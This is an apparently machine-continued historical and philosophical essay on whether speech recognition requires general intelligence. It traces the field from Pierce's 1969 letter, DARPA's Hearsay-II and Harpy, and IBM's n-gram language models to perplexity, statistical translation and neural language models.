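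Speech recognition also used to be separate from the language model in talking chatbots. When OpenAI first let people speak to ChatGPT, it used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another turned the reply into speech, so the language model never received the speaker's tone of voice. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound together, and in late July it began to replace the three-model system with the new model. Google had taken a similar approach with Gemini in 2023. Speech recognition is not a separate system in either model. Gemini Pro transcribed English YouTube videos with a word error rate of 4.9%, against 6.5% for Whisper, OpenAI's dedicated speech recogniser. It also translated speech from other languages and solved 86.5% of a standard set of school mathematics problems.

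Defenders of Bender's view can reply that purpose-built parts remain, since an existing speech model turned Gemini's audio input into features for the main network. They can also reply that developers trained these models on transcripts, translations and worked mathematics problems, and so may have built one system for many purposes without building a general one. Both points are reasonable, but neither is enough to defend the claim that different systems do the different jobs.

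Bender's account of generality barely covers a single trained network that transcribes, translates and calculates. She accepts that engineers can train the same type of algorithm separately for different tasks, but rejects the ambition to build a general learning algorithm as flexible as a person. Such a network falls between the two. Even so, its abilities need not come from one thing called intelligence, and improving one may not improve the others. Engineers would have to show that learning one task improved performance on another before they could call transcription a step towards the other abilities.

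Correlations between abilities offer some evidence of a common factor. David Ilić (2023) applied factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to the scores of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. One general factor accounted for 85% of the differences between models. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), a study of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. On either result, a model's scores on a few tests predict its scores on others fairly well, which should not be possible if the tests measure unrelated things.

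A critic can reply that the common factor is money, since developers who spend more on computing and data get models that are better at most things. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals. More importantly for speech recognition, these studies used written tests, so they cannot show whether a model that transcribes better also tends to reason better.

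The correlations show why people want a word for breadth. Suppose a hospital must choose between two programs that transcribe equally well, and one can also handle thousands of other tasks. A list of tasks would never be complete, and the hospital may care most about jobs nobody has thought to list. Bender's supporters could correctly answer that "general-purpose" describes this breadth without any comparison to human minds. But one can still ask whether a program needs to process sound before it can do most of the work that people do at a desk, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the program intelligent. Avoiding the word disposes of the claim that hearing is part of intelligence by definition, but it barely affects the claims about prerequisites, indicators and research stepping stones.

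### AI as a tool of cognitive science

Iris van Rooij and colleagues take a middle position in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). As Bender explains, they reject what they call makeism, the belief that engineers can rebuild human cognition in a computer and that doing so would explain it. But they want to keep using computational models to test theories about the mind. For example, a psychologist can ask whether any procedure could carry out a proposed mental process in a realistic amount of time.

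We can learn something about human hearing from a calculation without claiming that a computer hears. Suppose someone proposed that listeners compare what they hear with every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 20,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴³, strings of ten words. A brain that checked a billion a second would need around 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, so the theory must be wrong.

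Van Rooij and colleagues also offered a proof that makeism cannot succeed in practice. In the problem they defined, a learner receives examples of human behaviour in various situations and must find a program that behaves roughly as people do, at a rate better than chance. They argued that an efficient method for solving this problem would also solve one that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Michael Guerzhoy replied in 2024 that the proof assumes, without justification, that the examples of human behaviour could follow almost any pattern, whereas real behaviour has structure that a learning system may be well suited to find. This is a serious gap, because problems that are intractable in the worst case are often manageable in the cases that occur in practice.

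Bender doubts that cognitive scientists can reclaim the term "AI" while companies use it to advertise machines that match or exceed people. If they can, speech recognisers would have a role in the study of human hearing, separate from being products or milestones towards general AI. A recogniser that confused the same words as human listeners would suggest a hypothesis about how people hear, which psychologists could test on people. One that made fewer but quite different errors would be less useful for this research, though more useful in a hospital.

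## Whether recognising speech takes general intelligence

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, argued in 1969 that no machine could transcribe ordinary speech without something like a person's intelligence. On his view, a program that types up a doctor's appointment would need to know what the doctor and the patient are talking about. His letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", appeared in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* and also argued that the researchers trying to build such a machine were mostly wasting money. If Pierce was right, speech recognition is AI-complete, meaning that it requires general AI, and is therefore a poor milestone on the way there.

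### Pierce's letter and a draft reply

The machines of the time gave Pierce good reason for doubt. Bell Labs' 1952 digit recogniser got 97% of digits right, according to *Speech Recognition*, a set of lecture slides on the history of the field, and it worked for only one speaker. At that rate, it would get a whole seven-digit telephone number right 0.97⁷ = 81% of the time, so about one call in five would have reached a wrong number. Pierce estimated that recognisers in 1969 were 95% accurate with small vocabularies and few speakers, and he saw no profitable use for them.

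Pierce thought the trouble lay in speech itself, because spoken English is in general "simply not recognizable phoneme by phoneme or word by word". (A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the *b* and *p* in "bat" and "pat".) People follow speech because they have a general sense of what a conversation is about and can guess what the speaker said. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective that shares its title with Pierce's work, summarises his example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. The same sound reaches both, so the difference must come from what each listener already knows. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter" would need intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

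The train example supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that listeners combine the sound with expectations about what people are likely to say. A machine would therefore need expectations too, but it might acquire them differently than people do.

Furui reports that the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Pierce had also chaired a committee whose report greatly damaged machine translation research.

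An unsigned draft reply, dated 29 November 1969, survives among John McCarthy's computer files at Stanford. Its author admitted to answering more out of respect for Pierce's influence over research funding than for his arguments, but conceded a good deal. Speakers do often leave out sounds, and typing what they said in standard English often requires understanding it. The author then gave four reasons for carrying on:

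- Nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from the sounds and the grammar alone.
- A machine might write down the sounds as the speaker actually made them, and people or other programs might be able to use the result.
- When someone talks to a computer about a particular job, only certain messages make sense, and the program can know these limits as well as a person does.
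- Research on the meaning of English was advancing, though even more slowly than research on speech, and engineers could connect the two later.

The remark about how much a machine could do with sounds and grammar was the most damaging to Pierce's case, because it replaced his claim of impossibility with a quantity that someone could measure. A program by Raj Reddy could recognise 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, but the draft's author called this "not good enough" and hoped for useful results once computers were ten times faster.

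Neither Pierce nor the draft's author mentioned that Bell Labs had tested people's dependence on context forty years earlier. In 1929 Harvey Fletcher and John Steinberg asked trained listeners to write down nonsense syllables, each made of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant. The syllables had no meaning, so the listeners could not use a topic to guess them. Lippmann (1997) reports in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* that they still got only 2% of the syllables wrong in a quiet room. Lippmann also cites an experiment in which people wrote down letters that others spelled aloud. They missed 1.6% of the letters, whether the letters spelled a real word or an invented one.

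So people can recognise clear, careful speech with very little help from meaning. Pierce's claim is more plausible for mumbled conversation or speech on a noisy train, where some of the sound is missing. The amount of intelligence a recogniser needs therefore depends on the recording.

### Giving the machine knowledge

In 1971 the US Department of Defense's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year Speech Understanding Research programme, which cost $15 million according to the slides. The programme accepted Pierce's diagnosis that listeners rely on knowledge, and tried to put that knowledge into the machine. A study group under Allen Newell had recommended using six levels of knowledge, from the raw acoustics through words and sentences to meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) says people expected at the time that using the higher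 levels might require significant breakthroughs in artificial intelligence.

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the programme's targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. By 1976, a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrowly defined task. Its semantic error rate should be below 10%, and it should take no more than a few times as long as the speech on a computer running 100 million instructions a second. The planners gave these targets "a moderate chance of success".

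Hearsay-II, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken requests for documents. To measure semantic error, which is different from word error rate, the researchers counted a sentence as understood if the system produced the same database query that the correct words would have produced. A system that heard "show me the papers" as "show me papers" would have made a transcription error but no semantic error.

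Hearsay-II consisted of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that shared a store called the blackboard. One program cut the sound into segments and labelled them. Others proposed syllables and words, looked for words that could stand next to each other, predicted further words from the grammar and checked those predictions against the sound. Each program wrote its guesses on the blackboard with a rating, and a scheduler chose which guess to work on next. If the sound could be either "till" or "tell", followed by "Bob" and then either "rings" or "brings", the blackboard could hold all four versions of the phrase until other evidence ruled some out.

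Tests of Hearsay-II show how much the programme relied on expectations about what a speaker would say. Working from the sound alone, it proposed only about 75% of the words actually spoken. Each correct word competed with about 20 wrong ones and ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth. The programme had to use its grammar to find the missing words and choose among the candidates. In one experiment with 34 sentences, semantic error ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% as the researchers varied the vocabulary and grammar.

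Harpy, the other Carnegie Mellon system, used much of the same knowledge in a far simpler way. Before anyone spoke, a program built a single network from the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and the rules for how sounds change where words meet. The network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to build. Every path through it was one way of pronouncing a permitted sentence, and Harpy recognised speech by finding the path that best matched the sound.

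Harpy worked through the sound from left to right, keeping a score for each path and dropping those that fell too far behind. If the best path had 90 points and the cut-off was 20 points below that, Harpy would keep a path with 75 points and drop one with 60. This method, called beam search, takes longer where many paths score about the same than where one is clearly ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

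The speech scientist Dennis Klatt compared the finished systems in a 1977 review. The table combines the results with test details from Erman and colleagues. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allowed to come next. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean") came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the last system came from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences understood |
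|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 91% or 74% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 44% |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 24% |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. It needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, so it would easily have kept up with the speech on the fast computer the planners had imagined. On the machines of 1976, processing took 80 times as long as the speech itself.

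The ranking does not compare all the systems fairly, since they had different tasks and HWIM's grammar allowed about six times as many words at each step as Harpy's. But Harpy and Hearsay-II took the same test, and Harpy did better despite its less sophisticated reasoning. Erman and colleagues attributed this to Harpy's larger search, its better rules for sounds at word boundaries, and more tuning. They also thought that Harpy's design would run into difficulty on tasks that needed more complex knowledge. Even so, Harpy's result is some evidence against the view that recognising speech takes general intelligence, because the system relied on a compactly stored list of permitted sentences and had nothing like a listener's sense of what a conversation is about.

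Pierce could have accepted all this, because he had treated limited applications as a separate and narrower question. A system that handles a thousand words about one subject, in a grammar its engineers wrote, does much less than a general typewriter would. But the results show that acting on a spoken sentence can be easier than transcribing it. In its final tests, Hearsay-II made at least one wording error in 19% of sentences but got the meaning wrong in only 9%. Harpy understood 95% of its sentences, while the steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives its sentence accuracy as 91%.

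### Samuel on recognition and understanding

Arthur Samuel, who wrote one of the first programs that played draughts well, worked on speech at Stanford in these years and argued both sides of the question. In a 1975 talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Speech Recognition and other Esoteric Uses of Computers*, he said that the efforts of the 1950s had failed partly because computers were slow and partly because researchers had concentrated on recognition "when the problem was rather that of speech understanding". He compared this with machine translation, which had failed because translators need to know a great deal about the world as well as two languages.

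Samuel cited the telephone company's listening tests as evidence, saying that even trained operators scored surprisingly low on nonsense syllables over the best equipment. The listeners who had a 2% error rate in the 1929 test heard the voice directly through the air. Telephone lines remove the high frequencies that help people tell *s* from *f*, so both reports are probably right. Together they suggest that people need context more as the sound gets worse.

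Two years earlier, in the memo *The Case for the Voice Typewriter* (Samuel, 1973), he had argued almost the opposite. He wrote that understanding in the strict sense is much harder than transcription, and that the DARPA groups had therefore restricted themselves to subjects so narrow that their systems would probably have no commercial use. He advised companies to run a second, secret project on transcription. Executives would dictate letters by telephone, and the computer would transcribe them later from a queue. Typists would correct the output, and the system would be worth having once correcting a letter took no more work than typing it from scratch.

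Samuel's two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. His voice typewriter would still use meaning to choose between words that sounded alike, but it would not have to work out what the letter meant. A typist copying a contract does something similar. She knows that "the party of the first part" is more likely than "the party of the first park", but she can type the whole contract without knowing who owes what to whom. Neither Pierce nor the DARPA planners said much about this intermediate case, in which a machine has information about which words go together and little else.

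### IBM's alternative: the most probable words

Researchers at IBM were already working there. Erman and colleagues mention them in a footnote: IBM wanted to rely much less on the tight grammars and tasks of the DARPA projects, an approach usually called speech *recognition* to distinguish it from speech *understanding*. Frederick Jelinek, who led the work, treated the problem as one of decoding. A speaker has chosen a sequence of words, W. The voice, the room and the microphone turn it into audio, A. The machine receives A and has to find the W that is most probable given A. By the rules of probability,

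P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

The audio is the same whichever words the machine considers, so P(A) is the same for all of them and can be ignored. The machine therefore has to choose

the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

A program called the acoustic model computes P(A|W), the probability of hearing this audio if the speaker said those words. About every 10 milliseconds, the machine describes the sound with a short list of numbers, such as how loud it is at different pitches. It then treats each word as a chain of hidden states that roughly correspond to parts of sounds. Each state has its own probabilities of producing particular numbers and of passing to the next state. A learning procedure adjusts these probabilities until the model fits many hours of recorded speech that people have transcribed.

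P(W) is the probability, ignoring the audio, that someone would say those words. A language model estimates it, in the classic version by counting. Suppose a large collection of text contains "to recognise" 5,000 times, followed by "speech" 100 times. The probability of "speech" after "to recognise" is then 100/5,000, or 2%. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. Engineers call this a trigram model because each word's probability depends on a run of three words. They also reserve a little probability for runs that don't appear in the collection, since otherwise one new phrase would give a whole sentence a probability of zero.

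A standard illustration is the pair "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", which sound much alike when someone says them quickly. The numbers here are invented:

| Words | P(A\|W), from the sound | P(W), from the word counts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 0.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| wreck a nice beach | 0.5 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

"Wreck a nice beach" matches the sound slightly better, but people write "recognise speech" a thousand times as often. Multiplying each phrase's acoustic score by its frequency gives "recognise speech" a product 800 times larger, so the machine prints the right words. A human listener would give a reason for choosing them, perhaps that the speaker is giving a lecture about computers. The machine gets the same answer from a count, which supplies the expectations that Pierce said a listener needs without any understanding of what speech or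 a beach is.

In this example, counting would fail if the lecture were about an oil spill. A person would hear "wreck a nice beach" without difficulty, but the machine would choose it only if the phrase's probability rose from 10⁻⁹ to more than 8 × 10⁻⁷. A trigram model uses only the previous two words, so it cannot raise the probability in response to something the speaker said a minute ago.

Huang and colleagues recall that the method was controversial. Linguists knew that no natural language follows rules as simple as those in such a model, and many AI researchers doubted that anything so crude could stand in for the higher levels of Newell's list. The linguists were right about language, but the engineers needed only approximate odds. Lippmann gives figures for how much such odds narrow the choice of words. They are expressed as perplexity, the number of equally likely words the recogniser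 is in effect choosing between. On a 1,000-word naval database task, perplexity falls from 1,000 when any word may follow any other to 60 when the machine has a grammar. On newspaper sentences and telephone conversations, recognisers with vocabularies of more than 65,000 words had perplexities of 160 or less.

By 1997 the company Dragon was selling a dictation program for $695. It had a vocabulary of 23,000 words, needed 45 minutes of training on its owner's voice and transcribed 100 words a minute. This was close to what Samuel had proposed, except that it needed no typing pool. It still fell short of Pierce's general typewriter, because it depended on one patient person speaking into a good microphone.

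### Levinson's revolution and the claims of human parity

Despite the success of these methods, not everyone expected them to reach human performance. At a 1993 colloquium, Stephen Levinson introduced the session on advanced speech recognition and asked the speakers how their best systems compared with people. Both speakers and many in the audience said that the machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that systems with human-like performance would look a lot like the existing ones. In the published version of his remarks, *Speech Recognition Technology* (Levinson, 1995), he disagreed with both claims and called for "a revolution in our thinking".

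Levinson compared his colleagues to astronomers who believed that the sun goes round the earth. By adding epicycles (circles upon circles), those astronomers predicted the planets' positions better than the first sun-centred models did, but they couldn't explain what moved the planets. Once Newton could calculate the forces, he could work out the positions from them. Similarly, Levinson thought that a machine that could extract the meaning of a spoken message would be able to work out the words from it, while one that aimed at the words would eventually stop improving. He didn't count the DARPA tradition as the revolution he wanted, because it had used meaning only to improve transcription. He predicted painfully slow progress, then a change in the underlying science and, in 40 to 50 years, human-level recognition everywhere. He acknowledged that the majority might be right.

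Lippmann's comparisons had already given one reason to doubt Levinson. On recordings of spoken digit strings, the best machine got 0.72% of strings wrong, 80 times the 0.009% error rate of careful listeners. The digits were arbitrary, so the strings had no meaning and no digit gave a clue to the next. The listeners' advantage must therefore have come from better hearing, and understanding meaning would not have helped the machine catch up. Lippmann accordingly recommended basic research on modelling the sounds themselves and on coping with noise.

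Speech recognition improved from about 2010, when engineers began replacing the part of the acoustic model that scored individual sounds with many-layered neural networks, which learn what features of the signal to use. Huang and colleagues note that engineers could keep most of the older system around it. Neural networks also improved the language models, which were later used much more widely outside speech recognition.

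In 2016 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity on recorded telephone conversations. In 2017 researchers at IBM reported that their system made fewer errors than Microsoft's on the same test recordings, but concluded that it still made more than people did. The table gives word error rates, using Microsoft's revised figures.

| Group | Calls between strangers: machine | Calls between strangers: people | Calls to family and friends: machine | Calls to family and friends: people |
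|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 6.8% |

Microsoft and IBM disagreed because they had measured different people. Microsoft sent the recordings through a commercial transcription service's ordinary process, in which one person types and another corrects. IBM had several transcribers work on the same calls, with a further check, and reported the best transcriber's result. For calls to family and friends, IBM's human error rate was about 40% lower than Microsoft's, a far bigger difference than that between the two companies' speech recognition systems. Lippmann had earlier reported an even lower human error rate, under 4%, on calls between strangers.

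"Human parity" therefore meant parity with a professional doing a normal day's work. That is a reasonable standard for a company buying transcripts, but a weak basis for a claim about the human mind. IBM's researchers also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the calls between strangers appeared in the training recordings, which gave the machines another advantage. Even so, within the year both groups' figures on those calls were so close to those for people that the remaining dispute was over a percentage point or less.

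Levinson overestimated how long speech recognition would take and was wrong about the method. The systems of 2016 and 2017 still multiplied an acoustic score by a language score, much as the majority at the colloquium had expected. Deep neural networks were a revolution in engineering, but researchers didn't have to put meaning first to build these systems. The Microsoft system could transcribe a call about credit cards but could not have answered questions about it.

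### The errors that remain

Recognisers have improved since then, though unevenly. In July 2025 NVIDIA released Canary-Qwen, an English recogniser that joins a network for processing sound to an openly available language model. The company's own tests, rounded here, show how much the conditions matter:

| Recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Clearly read audiobooks | 1.6% |
| The same, with white noise as strong as the voice | 10% |
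| The same, with white noise about three times as strong | 31% |
| Company earnings calls in many accents | 10% |
| Office meetings | 10% |

Accuracy varies more in other languages. In November 2025 Meta released a family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages and reported a character error rate below 10% for 78% of them. This measure counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. Liang's 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, describes accuracy on well-recorded languages as near human. But when Liang ran OpenAI's Whisper on ten minutes of speech in each of 65 languages, the character error rate was above 30% in 16 of them. Liang also adapted two multilingual models to five endangered languages, and both kept making mistakes with features such as tone and consonant length, which can change one word into another.

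Speakers of less favoured varieties of English have a similar problem. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' recognisers and found average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Liang surveyed people in four American dialect communities, who described switching to another way of speaking or exaggerating their pronunciation to be recognised. Because these users compensate for the recogniser's weaknesses, the transcripts overstate how well it handles their usual speech.

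Most of these errors don't help Pierce's case. A highly intelligent person who has never learned Swahili can't transcribe it either, and the obvious way to improve a recogniser is to give it more recorded Swahili. Liang notes that transcribing one hour of a language recorded in the field can take an expert fifty hours or more, so the transcribed recordings that engineers need are scarce for reasons unrelated to the machine's intelligence. One could fairly answer that a child learns Swahili without any transcribed speech, and that learning from so little is itself a mark of general intelligence, but Pierce's claim was about what a finished machine must know rather than how it learns.

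Loud noise supports his view better, because people in a noisy room do rely on knowing what the conversation is about. Words that sound alike but do different jobs also support it better. Microsoft's researchers found that their system's errors were mostly like people's, with one large exception. It often confused "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn while thinking, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to tell the speaker to go on. People seldom mix these up, presumably because they are following what each person is trying to do.

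In an invented example from the lecture slides, a caller to an airline's telephone service asks for Boston, and the machine asks whether he said Austin. He says no and repeats "Boston", but the machine asks the same question again. Any person would have ruled out Austin after the first answer. An engineer can make the machine do the same by removing the rejected city from the list, which takes a line or two of code and no general intelligence. Similar fixes can repair much of what looks like a failure of understanding. A hospital can give its recogniser the patient's list of medicines, and a company can give its recogniser the names of the people at the meeting.

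Defending Pierce today would require finding errors that people avoid through general knowledge and that no such repair would fix. A researcher could look for them by collecting words that listeners catch and recognisers miss, then playing each word to new listeners without the rest of the conversation. If the new listeners also miss it, the original ones were relying on context. The researcher could then check whether that context was the previous few words, the topic, or an inference about the speaker's purpose that would take real thought. Some errors of the last sort quite likely exist, since people can talk about anything. A machine that matched the best human listener in every conversation might then need general intelligence.

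But this concerns the last few per cent. Pierce wrote that a general phonetic typewriter was impossible without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Recognisers did need a great deal of knowledge about English, which Canary-Qwen includes a whole language model to supply, but they did not need the intelligence. On audiobooks, dictation and telephone calls between strangers, machines that could do almost nothing else matched the error rates of professional transcribers.

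### Discovery or change of target

A critic may say that engineers succeeded by replacing a hard problem with an easier one. DARPA's planners wanted a machine that would respond correctly to what a person meant, while IBM wanted the right words on the page. Word error rate, which later became the main measure in DARPA's own evaluations, does not measure understanding. On this account, researchers learned nothing about intelligence because they had stopped requiring it.

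This is partly true. Transcription had little prestige at the start, and even in 1989 *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, an abstract from Bell Labs, called most uses of transcription "rather artificial" and described the task as arguably impossible without some ability to understand the message. If engineers had kept the DARPA programme's measure and gradually loosened its grammar, they would have had to solve much of language understanding, and their published results would have looked far worse for many more years.

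The charge fails against Pierce, though, because the typewriter was his example. He said that a machine would need intelligence even to write speech down, which is the task IBM's engineers took up. Hardly anyone would have disputed that it would need intelligence to *understand* speech. Samuel had distinguished the two tasks in 1973, but transcription might still have stalled at a modest level until machines could follow a conversation. It instead kept improving for forty years without that ability, though well-informed people had predicted otherwise.

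One could still argue that the real milestone was always understanding speech rather than transcribing it. But a system can be given the same words through a keyboard, so it would not need to hear to understand them. Hearing would still be needed to detect sarcasm, hesitation or fear in a voice, but nobody who called speech recognition a step towards general AI had that in mind.

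## What speech recognition research contributed to today's language models

IBM's speech recogniser included a language model that estimated how likely a person was to say a given string of words, without receiving any audio. Chatbots run on much larger models that also estimate how likely strings of words are. The language model is therefore the best evidence that speech recognition research was a step towards general AI.

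### Counting runs of words

Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that his group at IBM coined the terms "language model" and "acoustic model". At first, speakers read sentences generated by an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", and the grammar determined each sentence's probability. In about 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and had to estimate the probabilities. The linguist Stan Petrick had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. At the suggestion of the computer scientist John Cocke, the group counted trigrams (three-word sequences) instead.

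A trigram is a run of three words, and an n-gram is a run of n words. Most possible runs never appear in the text used for counting. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 5,000³, or 125 billion, trigrams, but a collection of 100 million words contains at most 100 million different trigrams, less than a thousandth of those possible. The recogniser still had to assign the unseen trigrams a probability above zero.

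Jelinek's group dealt with this by mixing three estimates. If f stands for a frequency in the collection, the probability of a word w₃ after the words w₁ and w₂ is

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

where the three weights λ add up to 1. Suppose nobody in the collection ever wrote "cancelled her violin", but "violin" follows "her" once in 1,000 times and makes up one word in 50,000 overall. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "violin" after "cancelled her" is 0 + 0.0003 + 0.000002, or about one in 3,300. That is low, but it leaves the recogniser free to print "violin" if the sound fits. Engineers call this smoothing.

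The method worked better with more text to count, but in the 1970s little text was in a form computers could read. In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Xiaochang Li, a historian of computing at Stanford University, describes how IBM's speech group got text from a federal antitrust case against the company. During the case, which ran from 1969 to 1982, a warehouse full of keypunch operators typed more than 100,000 pages of witness testimony onto punched cards. The speech group reused the testimony as a training collection of about 100 million words.

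### Perplexity

IBM also needed to measure how hard a recognition task was. The DARPA projects had used the branching factor, the average number of words that a grammar allowed to come next. Jelinek calls this a "false measure". If a grammar allows 100 next words but speakers choose one of them 99% of the time, the branching factor is 100 even though the next word is easy to predict. His group replaced it with perplexity, which accounts for the probabilities and is about 1.1 in this example if the other 99 words are equally likely.

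To score a language model on a text, one looks at the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next and converts it into bits, −log₂ p. A word with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and each further halving adds another. Then

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per word)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Encoding the words takes 3, 1, 2 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per word, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If it had given any of the words a probability of zero, the perplexity would have been infinite, which is another reason for smoothing.

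Jelinek points out that perplexity is only an approximate measure for speech, because it ignores how alike words sound. "Boston" and "Austin" are harder to tell apart than "Boston" and "Cincinnati", even if callers ask for all three equally often. This weakness later helped researchers develop language models, because they could compute perplexity from text alone and so compare and improve models without a recogniser. Developers still train language models to reduce the average in perplexity's exponent, although they average over pieces of words and usually use a different logarithm base.

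### Candide and machine translation

The language model's first big move outside speech was into translation. In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer went for walks after lunch and discussed where else their methods might work. They settled on translation and the stock market. Work on translating French into English began in 1987, in a project called Candide, and used the recognition formula with the letters changed. For a French sentence F, the program looked for

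the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E)

The formula treats the French speaker as someone who thought of an English sentence and then garbled it into French. P(F|E) comes from a translation model, which replaces the acoustic model, and P(E) comes from the same kind of language model as before. For "la maison bleue", a translation model that matches word to word might score "the house blue" slightly higher than "the blue house". The language model corrects this because English writers hardly ever put those words in that order.

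The group trained the program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. None of its members spoke French when they started, though several took a two-week immersion course. A reviewer for the 1988 Coling conference recommended rejecting the group's first results, writing that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The conference evidently published the paper anyway, since *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) lists it in the 1988 proceedings.

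Translation mattered more than speech for the reputation of these methods. Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of Li's history of the subject, explains that critics could dismiss the success in speech as signal processing, which engineers could unsurprisingly solve without linguistics. Li calls this the "alibi of acoustics". The argument did not apply to translation, where the input was already text and the task was to preserve its meaning.

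### Why researchers on language adopted the methods

In *Divination Engines* (2026), Li argues that IBM's speech group, besides inventing useful techniques, set aside linguistic knowledge and redefined speech as data that a computer could model without any account of what the words meant. The group's slogan was "There's no data like more data." In a summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, Li credits the group with spurring the spread of methods that are now standard throughout language processing and increasingly common in other fields.

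Green reports Li's finding that IBM adopted its data-intensive techniques before it had enough data to run them properly, because the company wanted to create demand for more powerful computers. Jelinek similarly recalls that IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that recognising speech would use a lot of it.

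Jelinek describes a more mixed attitude to linguistics at IBM than Li does. There was certainly hostility, and Church quotes Jelinek saying in 1988 that "anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". But Jelinek also says the group was dissatisfied with its crude n-grams and felt sure that grammar would improve them. In 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammatical structure of a large number of English sentences. Local housewives did the work under a high school dropout, since IBM wanted quantity and believed that amateurs' mistakes would cancel out. The group also tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, which didn't help. IBM's researchers seem to have kept looking for ways to use grammar that a machine could extract from data, and to have stayed with counting word sequences because it was hard to beat.

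Li's third argument is about evaluation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, DARPA funded speech and language research under what became known as the common task method. Every team got the same task and training data, and DARPA had all the systems scored on the same unseen test. Statistical systems did well under these rules, but in a passage Green quotes, Li argues that their particular advantage was being "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively". A computer can count the wrong words in a transcript in seconds, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a program has understood a paragraph. Researchers therefore worked on what they could score, and risked taking better scores as evidence that their systems understood language better.

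This warning is fair, and it applies to many of the benchmarks now used to measure progress towards general AI. But easy scoring also had a scientific benefit. In 1969, Pierce complained that speech researchers impressed sponsors with demonstrations from which nobody learned anything. A shared test made that much harder, and it let a team find out within hours whether an idea had helped.

Kenneth Church, who took part in the change, gives more ordinary reasons for it. By the late 1980s, he writes, researchers were stuck on AI-complete problems, funding had collapsed, and large collections of text were becoming available. Church and his allies proposed using the text for simple tasks, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb, because this was better than doing nothing. They wanted only a "seat at the table" and were surprised to take over the field. Church cites an analysis of 16,500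 computational linguistics papers that traces the start of the shift to 1988 and to two papers, IBM's on translation and one of his own.

Church worried that statistical methods had won so completely that students no longer learned the objections the linguist Noam Chomsky had raised to n-grams in the 1950s. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are missing", "are" has to agree with "keys", but a trigram model predicts the verb from only "the hall" and tends to give "is" a higher probability. Engineers had accepted such mistakes because attempts to fix rare cases broke more common ones. Church expected the easy gains to run out and researchers to then need richer linguistic theory. He was right that n-grams would reach a limit, but the models that replaced them learned most of this sort of agreement from text, without anyone giving them a grammar.

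### Neural networks

N-gram models treat every word as unrelated to every other, so counting "the cat slept on the sofa" in the training text does not help them predict "the dog slept on the armchair". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a language model that used a neural network instead of a table of counts. It turned each word into a list of numbers and adjusted the lists during training, so that words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. What the network learned about cats and sofas then also applied to dogs and armchairs. The model still output a probability for the next word, so researchers could compare it with n-gram models by perplexity.

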